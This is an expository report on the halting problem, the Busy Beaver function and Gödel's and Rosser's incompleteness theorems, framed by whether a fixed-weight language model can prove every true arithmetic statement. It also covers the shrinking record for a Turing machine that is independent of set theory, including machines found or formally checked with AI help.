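# Do Busy Beaver and other computability limits bound what a fixed-weight language model can prove, and does external input remove the bound?

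## Programs, proofs and the Busy Beaver function

A trained language model is a finite object made up of its weights, which are a very long list of numbers, and a comparatively short program that uses them to calculate how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Mathematicians proved in the 1930s that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and that no program that avoids mistakes can settle every question about whole numbers. The question is whether a language model shares these limits, so that it could never prove some true statements however long it ran. The answer might be different if the model can search the web, use a calculator, listen to a mathematician, draw random digits or read a measuring instrument, since this input might let it prove more than it could with its weights alone.

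The simplest case is a language model with fixed weights, the numbers set in training, which stay the same whatever the model reads or writes during use. The theorems are about a much simpler device, the Turing machine, and judging how far they apply to language models requires stating them exactly.

### The Turing machine

Alan Turing described his machine in 1936 as a mathematical model of computing by rule. It has a tape that is unlimited in both directions and divided into cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. A head is positioned over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of finitely many states, and a table specifies what it does for each combination of state and symbol under the head. Either it halts, or it writes a symbol, moves one cell left or right, and enters a state, possibly the same one. The table is the entire program, and the program's size is the number of states.

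A Turing machine can compute anything that a program in an ordinary programming language can, though slowly. Gregory Chaitin, in his lecture *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics*, compares Turing's notation to a primitive machine language and stresses that the machines are general-purpose. One Turing machine can read the table of another from its tape and imitate it step by step. "Program" and "Turing machine" are therefore interchangeable when the question is what can be computed at all. The only unrealistic part of a Turing machine is that its tape never runs out.

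In *The Busy Beaver Frontier* (2020), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a machine small enough to follow by hand, with two states, A and B. In state A, it writes a 1 and enters B, moving right if it found a 0 and left if it found a 1. In state B, it halts if it finds a 1. If it finds a 0, it writes a 1, moves left and enters A. The tape starts with 0 in every cell. The machine visits four cells, numbered 1 to 4 here from left to right, and starts in state A on cell 3.

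| Step | State and position | Reads | Action | Cells 1 to 4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, cell 3 | 0 | writes 1, moves right, enters B | 0 0 1 0 |
| 2 | B, cell 4 | 0 | writes 1, moves left, enters A | 0 0 1 1 |
| 3 | A, cell 3 | 1 | leaves the 1, moves left, enters B | 0 0 1 1 |
| 4 | B, cell 2 | 0 | writes 1, moves left, enters A | 0 1 1 1 |
| 5 | A, cell 1 | 0 | writes 1, moves right, enters B | 1 1 1 1 |
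| 6 | B, cell 2 | 1 | halts | 1 1 1 1 |

The machine stops on its sixth step, counting the halt as a step. A small change to the table would keep it from ever stopping. If state A, on reading a 0, wrote a 1, moved right and stayed in A, the head would find another 0 in every cell and keep moving right.

### The halting problem

The table makes it obvious that the altered machine runs forever, but an endless run is often harder to recognize. Watching a machine for long enough will reveal that it halts, if it does, but no amount of watching can show that it never will, since it might stop on the next step. The halting problem is to determine, for every program, whether it ever stops, and no program can solve it.

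Writers usually credit this theorem to Turing's 1936 paper, and *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) examines whether that credit is accurate. The short proof in circulation today starts by supposing that somebody has written a program H that takes the text of any program P and any input x, always finishes, and correctly reports whether P stops on x. One could then write a second program, D, that takes the text of a program P and uses H to check whether P stops when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H reports that P stops, and stops at once if H reports that P runs forever.

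If D stops when run on its own text, then H must have answered "it runs for ever", which was wrong. If D does not stop, then H must have answered "it stops", which was also wrong. Either way H is wrong about D, so no H can be right about every program.

Given any candidate for H, the argument builds a program on which that candidate fails. A different candidate may handle that program correctly, so the argument does not show that any one program's behaviour is impossible to establish. The proof also does not rule out a program that answers correctly in a great many cases and reports "unknown", or keeps running, in the others.

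The problem is no easier when restricted to machines that start on a blank tape, with 0 in every cell. Given a program P and an input x, one can build a machine that starts on a blank tape, writes x on it and then runs P. A program that solved the blank-tape problem would therefore solve the general one.

### How a conjecture becomes a program

Many mathematical questions can be restated as instances of the halting problem. An arithmetic statement is a sentence about whole numbers built from addition, multiplication, logical words such as "and" and "not", and the phrases "for all" and "there is". One example is Goldbach's conjecture of 1742, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. A program can go through the even numbers in order from 4, try all pairs of smaller primes for each, and halt if it reaches an even number that no pair adds up to. Each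 check ends after finitely many trials, so the program halts if the conjecture is false and runs forever if it is true.

People have written this program as a Turing machine, and a GitHub user named "Code Golf Addict" got it down to 27 states. Leng (2024) then verified the construction with Lean, a proof checker, or program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated axioms. Leng noticed that two of the states did the same thing, which cut the machine to 26 states, and soon afterwards reduced it to 25. A table with fifty entries is therefore enough to encode a question that has been open for almost three centuries. A computation by Oliveira e Silva, cited in *The Goldbach conjecture holds for every even integer greater than 2*, had reached 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> by 2013 without finding an exception. In September 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破*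 that an AI model had proved a weaker form, in which the two numbers need not be prime but must each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The original conjecture was still open.

A non-halting statement is an arithmetic statement equivalent to "this particular program never stops", and Goldbach's conjecture is the standard example. Not every arithmetic statement is obviously of this kind. The claim that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, like 11 and 13, has no obvious program behind it, because no single number could refute it. But non-halting statements are common, and running the program long enough will always expose a false one, though it can never confirm a true one.

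Aaronson, Yuri Matiyasevich and Stefan O'Rear built a 744-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of the primes, is false. Mathematicians have since obtained a proof of the hypothesis with the help of AI, as Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* recounts. This finite argument established that the machine will never halt, which running it for a billion years would not have done.

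### Theories and proofs

Mathematicians define such arguments precisely using a theory, which is a set of axioms that a program can list, together with the rules of logic. A proof in the theory is a finite sequence of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. This report repeatedly refers to Peano arithmetic (PA), which consists of the standard axioms for whole numbers, and Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), which is the usual foundation for all of mathematics. ZFC is ZF with the axiom of choice added.

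The rest of the argument depends on the requirement that a program can list the axioms. Without it, one could declare every true arithmetic statement an axiom and have a theory that proves them all, but nobody would have a way to find out what the axioms were. David Hilbert, whose programme for the foundations of mathematics shaped the work of both Gödel and Turing, had wanted a mechanical procedure for deciding whether a proof obeys the rules. By Chaitin's account, Turing took "mechanical procedure" to mean a machine. If a theory's axioms can be listed by a program, then a program can also go through all finite strings of symbols in order of length, pick out those that are proofs, and print the last line of each. It will take extremely long to reach anything interesting, but every statement that the theory can prove will eventually appear in the list.

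A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. It is sound if every arithmetic statement it proves is true. A theory refutes a statement if it proves the statement's negation. A statement is independent of a theory if the theory neither proves nor refutes it.

Soundness is a stronger requirement than consistency. A sound theory must be consistent, because a contradiction implies every sentence, including false ones such as 0 = 1. A consistent theory need not be sound. Suppose a machine M never halts, but some theory cannot prove this. If we add the axiom "M halts", the new theory is still consistent, because if the axiom led to a contradiction, the old theory could have used that fact to prove that M never halts. Yet the new theory proves a falsehood. Someone working inside it could detect the error only by finding a contradiction, and would never find one, so the absence of contradictions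 is weaker evidence of truth than it may seem.

If a machine halts, a theory like PA can prove that it does, because a step-by-step record of the run amounts to a proof. So if such a theory cannot prove the truth about whether a machine halts, that machine must run forever.

### The Busy Beaver function

The mathematician Tibor Radó disliked that the standard proof about the halting problem covers all machines at once. According to Quanta Magazine's *With Fifth Busy Beaver, Researchers Approach Computation’s Limits*, he grouped the machines by size to study the core of the problem in a simpler form, and in 1962 he published a game based on those groups.

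For any number n there are only finitely many n-state machines. The table has 2n entries, one for each state and symbol. Each entry either says "halt" or combines one of two symbols, one of two directions and one of n next states, so it has 4n + 1 possible contents, and there are (4n + 1)<sup>2n</sup> tables in all. Start every one of these machines on a blank tape. Throw away the ones that never halt. Among the rest, some machine takes the most steps before it halts, and that number of steps is the Busy Beaver number BB(n). If s(M) stands for the number of steps that a halting machine M takes, with the final halt included, then

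BB(n) = the largest s(M) among the n-state machines M that halt on a blank tape.

BB(n) is a definite whole number for every n, because a finite collection of whole numbers has a largest member. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) uses S(n) for the same function, because BB(n) in older papers meant the largest number of 1s that a halting machine leaves on its tape.

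| States | Possible machines | BB(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 |
| 2 | 6,561 | 6 |
| 3 | 4,826,809 | 21 |
| 4 | 6,975,757,441 | 107 |
| 5 | 16,679,880,978,201 | 47,176,870 |

The first value is 1, because a one-state machine either halts after one step, on the first 0 it reads, or keeps moving in the same direction and reading 0s forever. No halting two-state machine runs longer than the six-step example above. Radó's student Shen Lin settled the three-state case, and Allen Brady settled the four-state case, which Radó had thought hopeless. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state champion in 1989, and in 2024 an online collaboration used the proof checker Coq (now called Rocq) to prove that no halting five-state machine runs longer.

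Those 35 years reflect the difficulty of turning a lower bound into an exact value. Finding a machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps gives a lower bound, which a computer can confirm in moments. Proving that this is the exact value requires showing that every five-state machine still running after that many steps will run forever, which means solving the halting problem for each of them separately. Nobody has finished this task for six-state machines. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives a lower bound from a machine that a contributor found in June 2025. The bound is too large for ordinary notation, but three towers of 10s, in which each 10 is the exponent of the one below, give a sense of its size. The first tower has eight 10s, the second has as many 10s as the value of the first, and the third has as many 10s as the value of the second. BB(6) is larger than the value of the third tower.

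### Why no program computes BB

No program can compute BB(n) from n, because we could use such a program to solve the halting problem, which no program can solve. To find out whether an n-state machine M halts on a blank tape, we could compute BB(n) and run M for that many steps. If M had not halted by then, it never would, because BB(n) is the longest that any halting n-state machine can run on a blank tape.

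This argument doesn't need the exact value of BB(n). Any upper bound on BB(n) would also work as a deadline, so no program can compute such a bound for every n. Conversely, a device that answered halting questions could compute BB by discarding the machines that never halt and running the others to the end, so knowing BB is equivalent to being able to solve the halting problem.

Aaronson also shows that BB eventually outgrows every function that a program can compute. Suppose a machine with c states computes such a function f. For any n, a second machine can write n on a blank tape, compute f(n), and then idle for more than f(n) steps before halting. Writing n takes only about as many states as n has binary digits, so the second machine needs c states plus a small multiple of log n. For all sufficiently large n, this total is less than n, so BB(n) is greater than f(n).

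Anyone who knew BB(25) could in principle decide Goldbach's conjecture by running the 25-state Goldbach machine for BB(25) steps and checking whether it had stopped. No physical computer could perform a run that long. Blanchard and colleagues point to a second connection that does not depend on the run, which is that a proof of the value of BB(25) would have to account for every 25-state machine, including the one that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach.

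Uncomputability is a property of the whole function, not of any single value. A program that prints 47,176,870 and stops correctly computes BB(5). Correct programs also exist for BB(6) and BB(1000), though nobody knows which numbers they should print. Likewise, for any fixed n, a finite table could list whether each n-state machine halts. But no single program can supply the right value, or the right table, for every n. Aaronson thinks each further value, if people can know it at all, will require new ideas and eventually new axioms.

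## Why no program can settle every arithmetic statement

A program that could settle every arithmetic statement could also settle every halting question, because "this machine halts" translates into an arithmetic statement. No program can settle every halting question, so none can settle every arithmetic statement. The full argument uses three premises about a program P.

1. P is a finite program that lists arithmetic statements one after another, without any further input.
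2. Every statement that P lists is true.
3. For every arithmetic statement, P eventually lists either that statement or its negation.

Any two of these are compatible, but all three together lead to a contradiction.

### From the premises to a contradiction

A single number can encode an entire run of any Turing machine M, much as a text file is one long binary number, and checking that a number encodes a correct run takes only arithmetic. So "M halts on a blank tape" can be restated as "there is a number that encodes a run of M from a blank tape to a halt", and a program can write out this statement from M's table. In 1970 Matiyasevich, completing work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, proved that the statement can even take the form "this polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*).

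To find out whether M halts, we can run P until either "M halts" or its negation appears. One of them will appear by premise 3, and it will be true by premise 2. The translator and P together would therefore form a program that correctly answers every halting question, but no such program exists. Aaronson, in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, recommends teaching incompleteness this way because it makes the result a corollary of Turing's theorem.

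The argument relies on each statement being either true or false, whether or not anyone knows which. That is hard to doubt for statements of the form "M halts", the only kind the argument uses. So the contradiction would arise even if P settled only halting questions.

### Giving up one premise at a time

If premise 1 did not include the word "finite", an infinite table of all true arithmetic statements would settle every arithmetic statement, but nobody could write it down. The effect of allowing further input depends on where the input comes from.

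It matters that Premise 3 covers every arithmetic statement, because programs can settle some narrower classes. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that a program can settle every statement about whole numbers that uses addition but not multiplication, and Thoralf Skolem did the same in 1930 for multiplication without addition. Alfred Tarski found a program that settles every such statement about the real numbers, even with both operations allowed. The language of Tarski's theory cannot single out the whole numbers among the reals, so it cannot encode the runs of machines.

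Without premise 3, P may give no answer for some statements. For example, a program that lists the theorems of PA makes no errors if PA is sound, but it leaves some statements unanswered. Poonen (2012) points out in *Undecidable problems* that there must be infinitely many unanswered statements. If there were only finitely many, adding a table of their correct answers would produce a program that satisfies all three premises.

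Someone waiting for P to settle a statement cannot tell whether P ever will. A second program that listed exactly the statements P will never settle would help, but no such program exists for a theory like PA. If one did, running both programs would eventually show whether any given statement is provable, refutable or neither, which would give a method for deciding whether a statement is a theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a proof that no such method exists for any consistent theory with basic arithmetic.

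Without premise 2, P can make errors. A program that lists every statement along with its negation satisfies the other two premises but is useless. Forbidding contradictions does not help much. A program that treats 0 and 1 as the only numbers, and takes 1 + 1 to be 0, can check any "for all" by trying both numbers. It settles every statement and never contradicts itself, but it gets elementary sums wrong.

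A program may get elementary arithmetic right, list every logical consequence of what it lists, and never contradict itself, yet still be wrong about subtler matters. Gödel and J. Barkley Rosser showed that such a program cannot settle every arithmetic statement either. Programs that may err and later withdraw an answer are a separate case. Turing was willing to accept errors, and remarked in a 1947 lecture that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (excerpted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*).

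### Gödel and Rosser: from truth to consistency

Kurt Gödel proved his incompleteness theorems in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems I* in 1931, five years before Turing described his machines. The theorems concern theories rather than programs, but the difference is small because a program can list the theorems of any theory. From here on, T is a theory with enough arithmetic to trace a program's run step by step. The first incompleteness theorem, in its modern form, is that if T is consistent, some arithmetic statement is independent of T.

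Gödel's idea is easiest to follow with a machine. Let G be a machine that searches through all the proofs in T for a proof that G itself never halts, and halts if it finds one. (G can work with its own table in the same way that the program D, in the proof about the halting problem, could run on its own text.)

Suppose T proves "G never halts". Then G will find that proof and halt. The record of its run gives a proof in T that G halts, so T is inconsistent. If T is consistent, it therefore has no proof that G never halts. Finding such a proof is the only thing that could make G halt, so G runs forever, and "G never halts" is a true statement that T cannot prove.

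T might still refute the statement by proving "G halts". A sound theory cannot prove this falsehood, but a theory that is only consistent could, just as a theory can contain the false axiom "M halts" without producing a contradiction. To exclude this, Gödel assumed ω-consistency, which is stronger than consistency. A theory is not ω-consistent if it proves that some number has a certain property but also proves that 0 lacks it, that 1 lacks it, and so on for every number. A theory that proved "G halts" would not be ω-consistent, because it could also prove that G has not halted by step 1, by step 2, and so on.

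Gödel could have assumed soundness, which is simpler than what he did assume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes his choice to the philosophical climate of Vienna, where some of his colleagues were suspicious of the notion of truth. Aaronson gives a compatible technical explanation, which is that T cannot express its own soundness. Gödel's proof of the second theorem required reasoning about the first theorem within T, and the first theorem could not have been expressed in T if it had assumed soundness.

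Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936, using a sentence that amounts to "for every proof of this sentence, there is a shorter disproof". Amit Sahai, in a comment under Aaronson's post, turned this trick into a machine, R, which searches the proofs in T for one that R halts or one that R never halts. R halts if it first finds a proof that it never halts, and loops forever if it first finds a proof that it halts. In either case, T can prove what R actually did by tracing the run, which contradicts the proof that R found. So a consistent T proves neither statement, and R searches forever.

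If P has to be consistent but not necessarily truthful, it could be used for a different task. Given a machine that answers "yes" or "no" if it halts, P would report the right answer whenever the machine halts, but might report either answer if the machine runs forever. Aaronson calls this task the Consistent Guessing Problem. No program can do it, because one could build a machine that obtains the program's guess about its own answer and then gives the opposite answer. *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* proves that a device that could do this task would still not be enough to solve the halting problem. Rosser's theorem therefore rules out programs that would be strictly less powerful than a halting decider.

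### The second incompleteness theorem

"T is consistent" is also an arithmetic statement, usually written Con(T). It is a non-halting statement because it is equivalent to the claim that a program searching T for a proof of 0 = 1 never halts. The second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent, T does not prove Con(T). This theorem requires T to contain slightly more arithmetic than the first does, but PA and ZF both contain enough.

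The machine G gives a short proof, close to the one in *Godel second incompleteness theorem by Turing machines*.

1. If G halts, T is inconsistent, as shown above. So if T is consistent, G never halts.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1. So T proves "if Con(T), then G never halts".
3. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove "G never halts".
4. G would then find this proof and halt, so T would be inconsistent.

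Step 2 is the difficult part. Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel's theorems*, also describes this formalization inside T as the essential part of the proof. Gödel only outlined it, and David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the first detailed version in 1939. The result also depends on how T expresses "provable". If a proof counts only when no earlier proof in the list proves the negation, as in Rosser's trick, then T can prove its own "consistency" in that altered sense.

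Saitou and Noguchi (2026) report a complete check of both theorems in Lean in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*. They knew of no earlier check that stayed entirely within arithmetic. Their version of the first theorem assumes that T never proves a false claim that some program halts, while the second assumes only that T is consistent.

The argument shows that G never halts if T is consistent, and T proves this conditional too. T cannot prove that G never halts because it has no proof of its own consistency. A person needs some other reason to believe that T is consistent before concluding that G runs forever. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose, who argued from Gödel's theorem that the mind is not a machine, have to address this need for a separate reason.

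A theory's consistency may be provable in a different theory. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that PA is consistent, using a form of induction that goes beyond PA, and ZF proves it as well. The second theorem also gives an example of a theory that is consistent but unsound. Since PA does not prove Con(PA), adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA does not create a contradiction. Aaronson calls such theories "self-hating".

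### The order of the quantifiers

The argument shows that for every program P that lists only true statements, there is an arithmetic statement that P misses. Which statement is missed depends on the program, and no single statement is missed by all such programs. Similarly, for every whole number there is a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others.

The second claim is false. For any arithmetic statement, such as Goldbach's conjecture, one program prints the statement and stops, and another prints its negation and stops. One of the two prints a true statement, just as some program prints the correct value of any single Busy Beaver number. Poonen notes that a single yes-or-no question is therefore never undecidable in the computational sense, even if nobody knows which program answers it correctly.

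The same holds for any finite list of yes-or-no questions. *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018) gives the general argument: n questions have 2<sup>n</sup> possible tables of answers, and one of them is entirely correct. For ten open problems in arithmetic, there are 1,024 short programs that each print ten answers, and one of them gets all ten right. That program doesn't prove its answers, and a reader would have no reason to trust it over the other 1,023. But premise 2 requires only that what P lists is true, not that anyone could know it is true.

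Although each statement has a correct program, no single program can handle all the statements. Combining the separate programs would require choosing the correct one for each of infinitely many statements, and a finite program that made every choice correctly would satisfy all three premises, which is impossible.

Which statement a program fails to settle depends on the program. If a theory meets the theorem's conditions, one can use a program that lists its axioms to compute a specific statement that the theory can neither prove nor disprove. *Turing universality, computability, and incompleteness in hypergraph Turán theory* (2026) does this for a branch of combinatorics. It uses the program to build such a statement, the theory's Rosser sentence, and converts that sentence into assertions that differ for different lists of axioms. The assertions are about hypergraphs, which are networks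 whose links can join more than two points.

*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) applies Rosser's theorem to a sequence of AI systems, each with its own theory, and finds for the nth system a sentence ρ<sub>n</sub> that it leaves undecided. The next system could still settle ρ<sub>n</sub>, since one can always add an undecided statement to a theory as a new axiom. If the enlarged theory is still consistent, it leaves some other statement undecided, and no sequence of such additions that a program could carry out will produce a complete theory.

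### Undecidable problems and independent statements

The word "undecidable" has two meanings, which causes much of the confusion about these theorems. An undecidable problem is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions that no single program answers correctly in every case. The halting problem is one, though many of its individual questions are easy. Logicians also often call a single statement "undecidable" when a given theory can neither prove nor refute it. Such a statement is said to be independent of the theory. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is independent of ZFC if ZFC is consistent, but it isn't an undecidable problem because it is only one question.

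If a problem is undecidable, every sound theory that can express its questions leaves infinitely many of them independent. If only finitely many were independent, a program could answer every question by searching the theory's proofs and looking up the exceptions in a table. Independence is relative to a theory, because another theory may settle questions that the first leaves open.

Infostory's *Alan Turing On Computable Numbers* (2013) conflates two kinds of undecidability. It says Turing argued that there is no universal method of decision and that, hence, "mathematics will always contain undecidable (as opposed to unknown) propositions". The premise is about a method for infinitely many questions, while the conclusion is about individual propositions and mentions no theory. A correct version would be that whichever sound theory mathematicians adopt, some propositions will be independent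 of it. Aaronson does name a theory in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, where he describes a machine whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle, assuming ZFC is consistent.

History of Information's *Alan Turing Publishes "On Computable Numbers"* contains a plainer error, the claim that Gödel showed arithmetic to be "both inconsistent and incomplete". No theory can be both, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement and is therefore complete.

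Similar mistakes occur in writing about AI. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* is mostly accurate about what the theorems imply, but it says no one can build a verifier that decides whether "a given AI program" will ever enter an unsafe state. The theorems rule out a single verifier that works for every program, but a proof that a particular program is safe may still be easy to find. As Zhang (2026) correctly writes in *What AI Cannot Solve*, these limits "do not make every individual instance unsolvable".

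A recent result in physics shows how much decidability and provability can differ. Physicists call a grid of interacting quantum particles frustration-free if a single state of the whole grid minimizes the energy of every neighbouring pair. The problem is to determine, from the rule by which neighbours interact, whether grids of every size are frustration-free. Shiraishi (2026), in *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable*, proves that for any fixed number d of basic states per particle, a program can decide this. For each d, there is a grid size L(d) such that any rule that gives a frustration-free grid at that size does so at every size. Each d allows infinitely many rules, so the program can't just look up the answers in a finite table.

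The proof that L(d) exists turns the question into infinitely many polynomial equations and uses a theorem of Hilbert's to show that finitely many of them imply all the rest. It gives no general way to find which ones. No program can compute a suitable L(d) for every d, and Shiraishi shows that L grows at least as fast as the Busy Beaver function, up to a rescaling of its input.

Shiraishi also constructs a rule that is frustration-free exactly when ZFC is consistent, by encoding a machine that searches ZFC for a contradiction. By the second incompleteness theorem, if ZFC is consistent, the rule is frustration-free but ZFC cannot prove it. The statement is therefore independent of ZFC, even though it is an instance of a decidable problem. For this value of d, ZFC proves that a sufficient grid size exists, but there is no specific size that ZFC can prove sufficient. If there were, a finite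 calculation at that size would give a proof in ZFC that ZFC is consistent.

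## Where a theory stops proving Busy Beaver values

ZF can prove that BB(5) is 47,176,870, but like every sound theory, it proves only finitely many values of the Busy Beaver function. Each theory has a cut-off, the smallest number of states from which onwards it proves no value. Aaronson explains in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* (2025) that a value is out of reach when the theory has no proof of "BB(n) = k" for any explicit whole number k. The number must be explicit because every theory proves that BB(n) equals BB(n).

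A sound theory T whose proofs a program can list proves only finitely many Busy Beaver values. If T proved infinitely many, a program could find an upper bound on BB(n) for any n by searching T's proofs for one that ends in "BB(m) = k", with m at least n. The search would always succeed, and k would be the true value of BB(m) because T is sound. BB(m) is at least as large as BB(n), since adding states that a machine never enters does not shorten its run, so k would be an upper bound on BB(n). But no program can compute an upper bound on BB(n) for every n.

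If T proves a Busy Beaver value, it can also prove every smaller one. For example, if T proves the value of BB(7), it can determine BB(6) by tracing every six-state machine for BB(7) steps, because any that are still running at that point will never halt.

Above the cut-off, T can still prove that BB(n) is at least its true value, by reproducing the longest halting run, but it cannot prove that all the machines still running when that run ends will never halt.

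### A machine that searches for a contradiction

The argument above shows that a cut-off exists but not where it is. A second argument, which Aaronson presents alongside a version of the first, gives a number. Let M be a machine that goes through the proofs in T one by one and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. Suppose M has n states, T is consistent, and T proves "BB(n) = k".

1. M never halts, because T contains no contradiction to find. In particular, M is still running after k steps, and T can prove this by tracing those steps.
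2. T also proves that no n-state machine halts after more than k steps, since that is part of what "BB(n) = k" means. So T proves that M never halts.
3. T can prove that M would halt if T were inconsistent. So T proves Con(T).
4. By the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent T cannot prove Con(T).

T therefore cannot prove a value of BB(n). The same steps work for any number of states above n, so the size of M is an upper bound on the cut-off. This argument needs only consistency, while the first needed soundness, so a consistent but unsound theory cannot prove even a wrong value for BB(n).

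Step 3 requires T itself to prove that M halts if and only if T is inconsistent. It is not enough for this equivalence to be true. If ZF is consistent, then a one-state machine that moves right forever halts if and only if ZF is inconsistent, because the machine never halts and ZF has no contradiction. Yet ZF easily proves that this machine never halts. Aaronson uses a similar example to explain why his theorems require an "explicit" machine.

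The result also assumes that T is consistent, which T itself cannot prove. If ZF could prove that it has no proof of some statement, it would prove its own consistency, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement. A commenter called Fergus concludes under Aaronson's post that proving something independent of ZFC requires a stronger theory. Every upper bound below on the cut-off of ZF therefore assumes that ZF is consistent.

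### What a single value would add to PA

Oscar Cunningham noticed that the same reasoning makes a Busy Beaver value a powerful axiom. Suppose we add the statement "BB(n) = b" to PA, where b is the true value, and some n-state machine searches a theory T for a contradiction, halting only if it finds one. If T is consistent, the enlarged PA can prove that the machine is still running after b steps and therefore never halts. This proves Con(T), even if T is far stronger than PA. For example, if ZF is consistent, PA with the true value of BB(215) would prove that it is, which ZF itself cannot do.

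Logicians rank theories by consistency strength. One theory ranks above another if its consistency implies the other's but not the reverse. At the top are theories with large cardinal axioms, which assert the existence of infinite sets too large for ZFC to prove they exist. The theories "PA plus the true value of BB(n)", for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, eventually rank above any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. Cunningham, whose comment Aaronson reproduces, had assumed that no simple sequence of theories could rise above all the large cardinal theories. No program can list the axioms for this sequence, because doing so would mean computing BB.

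The value of BB(n) probably gives much more information than whether one theory is consistent. It can be used to determine which n-state machines halt, and for some of them that may be harder to prove than for the machine that searches for a contradiction in the theory. Aaronson conjectures that no statement of the form "BB(n) = k" is equivalent to Con(ZF) or to Con(PA).

### The record for ZF

Until 2015 hardly anyone had asked how many states a Turing machine needs to search for a contradiction in set theory. The question matters to an old debate about whether independence affects only absurdly complicated statements of arithmetic. Aaronson concedes that a small machine need not encode a natural question, but the number of states at least gives a definite measure of how simple the statement is.

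Yedidia, a student of Aaronson's at MIT, obtained the first figure. His *A relatively small turing machine whose behavior is independent of set theory* (2015) described a machine with 340,943 states, and in 2016 he and Aaronson reduced it to 7,910. They estimated that a machine searching directly for contradictions would have needed millions of states, because it would have to contain the axioms, the language they are written in and the rules of logic. Aaronson's announcement describes the three ideas that eliminated most of those states.

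The first was to avoid logic and search for a counterexample to a statement about graphs, or networks of points and links. Harvey Friedman had devised such statements and shown that they were unprovable in strong set theories, and a search of this kind is easier to program. The second was to have the machine write a program on its tape and then interpret it. The interpreter took about 4,000 states however long the program was, and the change cut the total roughly tenfold. The third was to write that program with fewer states than the obvious one per bit. Every state in an n-state machine has to specify which state comes next, which takes about log n bits, and parts of the program can be stored in those choices. This saved up to a further factor of five.

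Because the 7,910-state machine relies on Friedman's work, knowing that it runs forever requires assuming the consistency of a theory stronger than ZFC. Friedman's claim that his statement is independent also has no published proof, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. Stefan O'Rear removed both problems within weeks by returning to a direct search for contradictions in set theory, using an adapted version of Yedidia's programming language. By mid-May 2016 he had his machine down to 1,919 states, which lowered the bound on knowable Busy Beaver values, as Aaronson noted in *Three announcements*. O'Rear soon reduced the machine to 748 states.

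Progress then slowed. Johannes Riebel removed three more states in a bachelor's thesis. Aaronson's *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on* reported the result in 2023. Rohan Ridenour and Andrew J. Wade made larger cuts over the next two years, and Wade wrote a new compiler, a program that translates a higher-level language into a Turing machine's transition table. The table below follows BusyBeaverWiki. Its editors warn that no authoritative history exists and that they pieced theirs together from blog posts and the discoverers' reports.

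| States | Date | Discoverer | AI credited | Linked Rocq proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | none | no |
| 1,919 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | none | no |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | none | no |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel | none | no |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | none | no |
| 636 | August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | none | no |
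| 588 | 12 July 2025 | Andrew J. Wade | none | no |
| 549 | 16 July 2025 | Andrew J. Wade | none | no |
| 432 | 19 August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade | none | no |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | none | no |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira | ChatGPT for the discovery, Claude for the formal proof | yes |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer | ChatGPT for the discovery, GPT and Claude for the formal proof | yes |
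| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Claude for the formal proof | yes |

In early September 2026, a Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), wished that AI companies would "pour money into" shrinking the machine, and gave the record as 549 states, unaware that Wade had reached 432 a year before. Five weeks later, the record halved in ten days. ChatGPT helped find two of the four new machines. Claude helped with the formal proofs for three, and Ketchersid used it to check Mira's machine. The credits list no AI for the 335-state machine, and list it only for the formal proof of the 215-state machine.

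Part of the reduction came from a different choice of theory. Instead of ZF, a machine can search any theory that is consistent exactly when ZF is, provided that a weak theory can prove the equivalence. The 230-state machine uses a theory that theHigherGeometer called "surprisingly 'small'", since it appears to need only one axiom schema (a template that generates infinitely many axioms). Having fewer axioms and schemas to encode shortens the program written on the tape.

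The formal proofs matter because nobody can test these machines by running them. A correct machine runs forever if ZF is consistent, but so might a faulty one stuck in a loop, and ZF may be able to prove that the faulty one never halts. Yedidia and Aaronson ran their machines for about a day, and none halted. That meant very little, because a machine built with the same tools to test whether all perfect squares are below 5 took more than an hour to reach 9. Before the formal proofs existed, Busy Beaver researchers Shawn Ligocki and House discussed the results up to 432 states. Ligocki thought the newer ones were about as believable as Riebel's, but considered all of them vulnerable to minor bugs.

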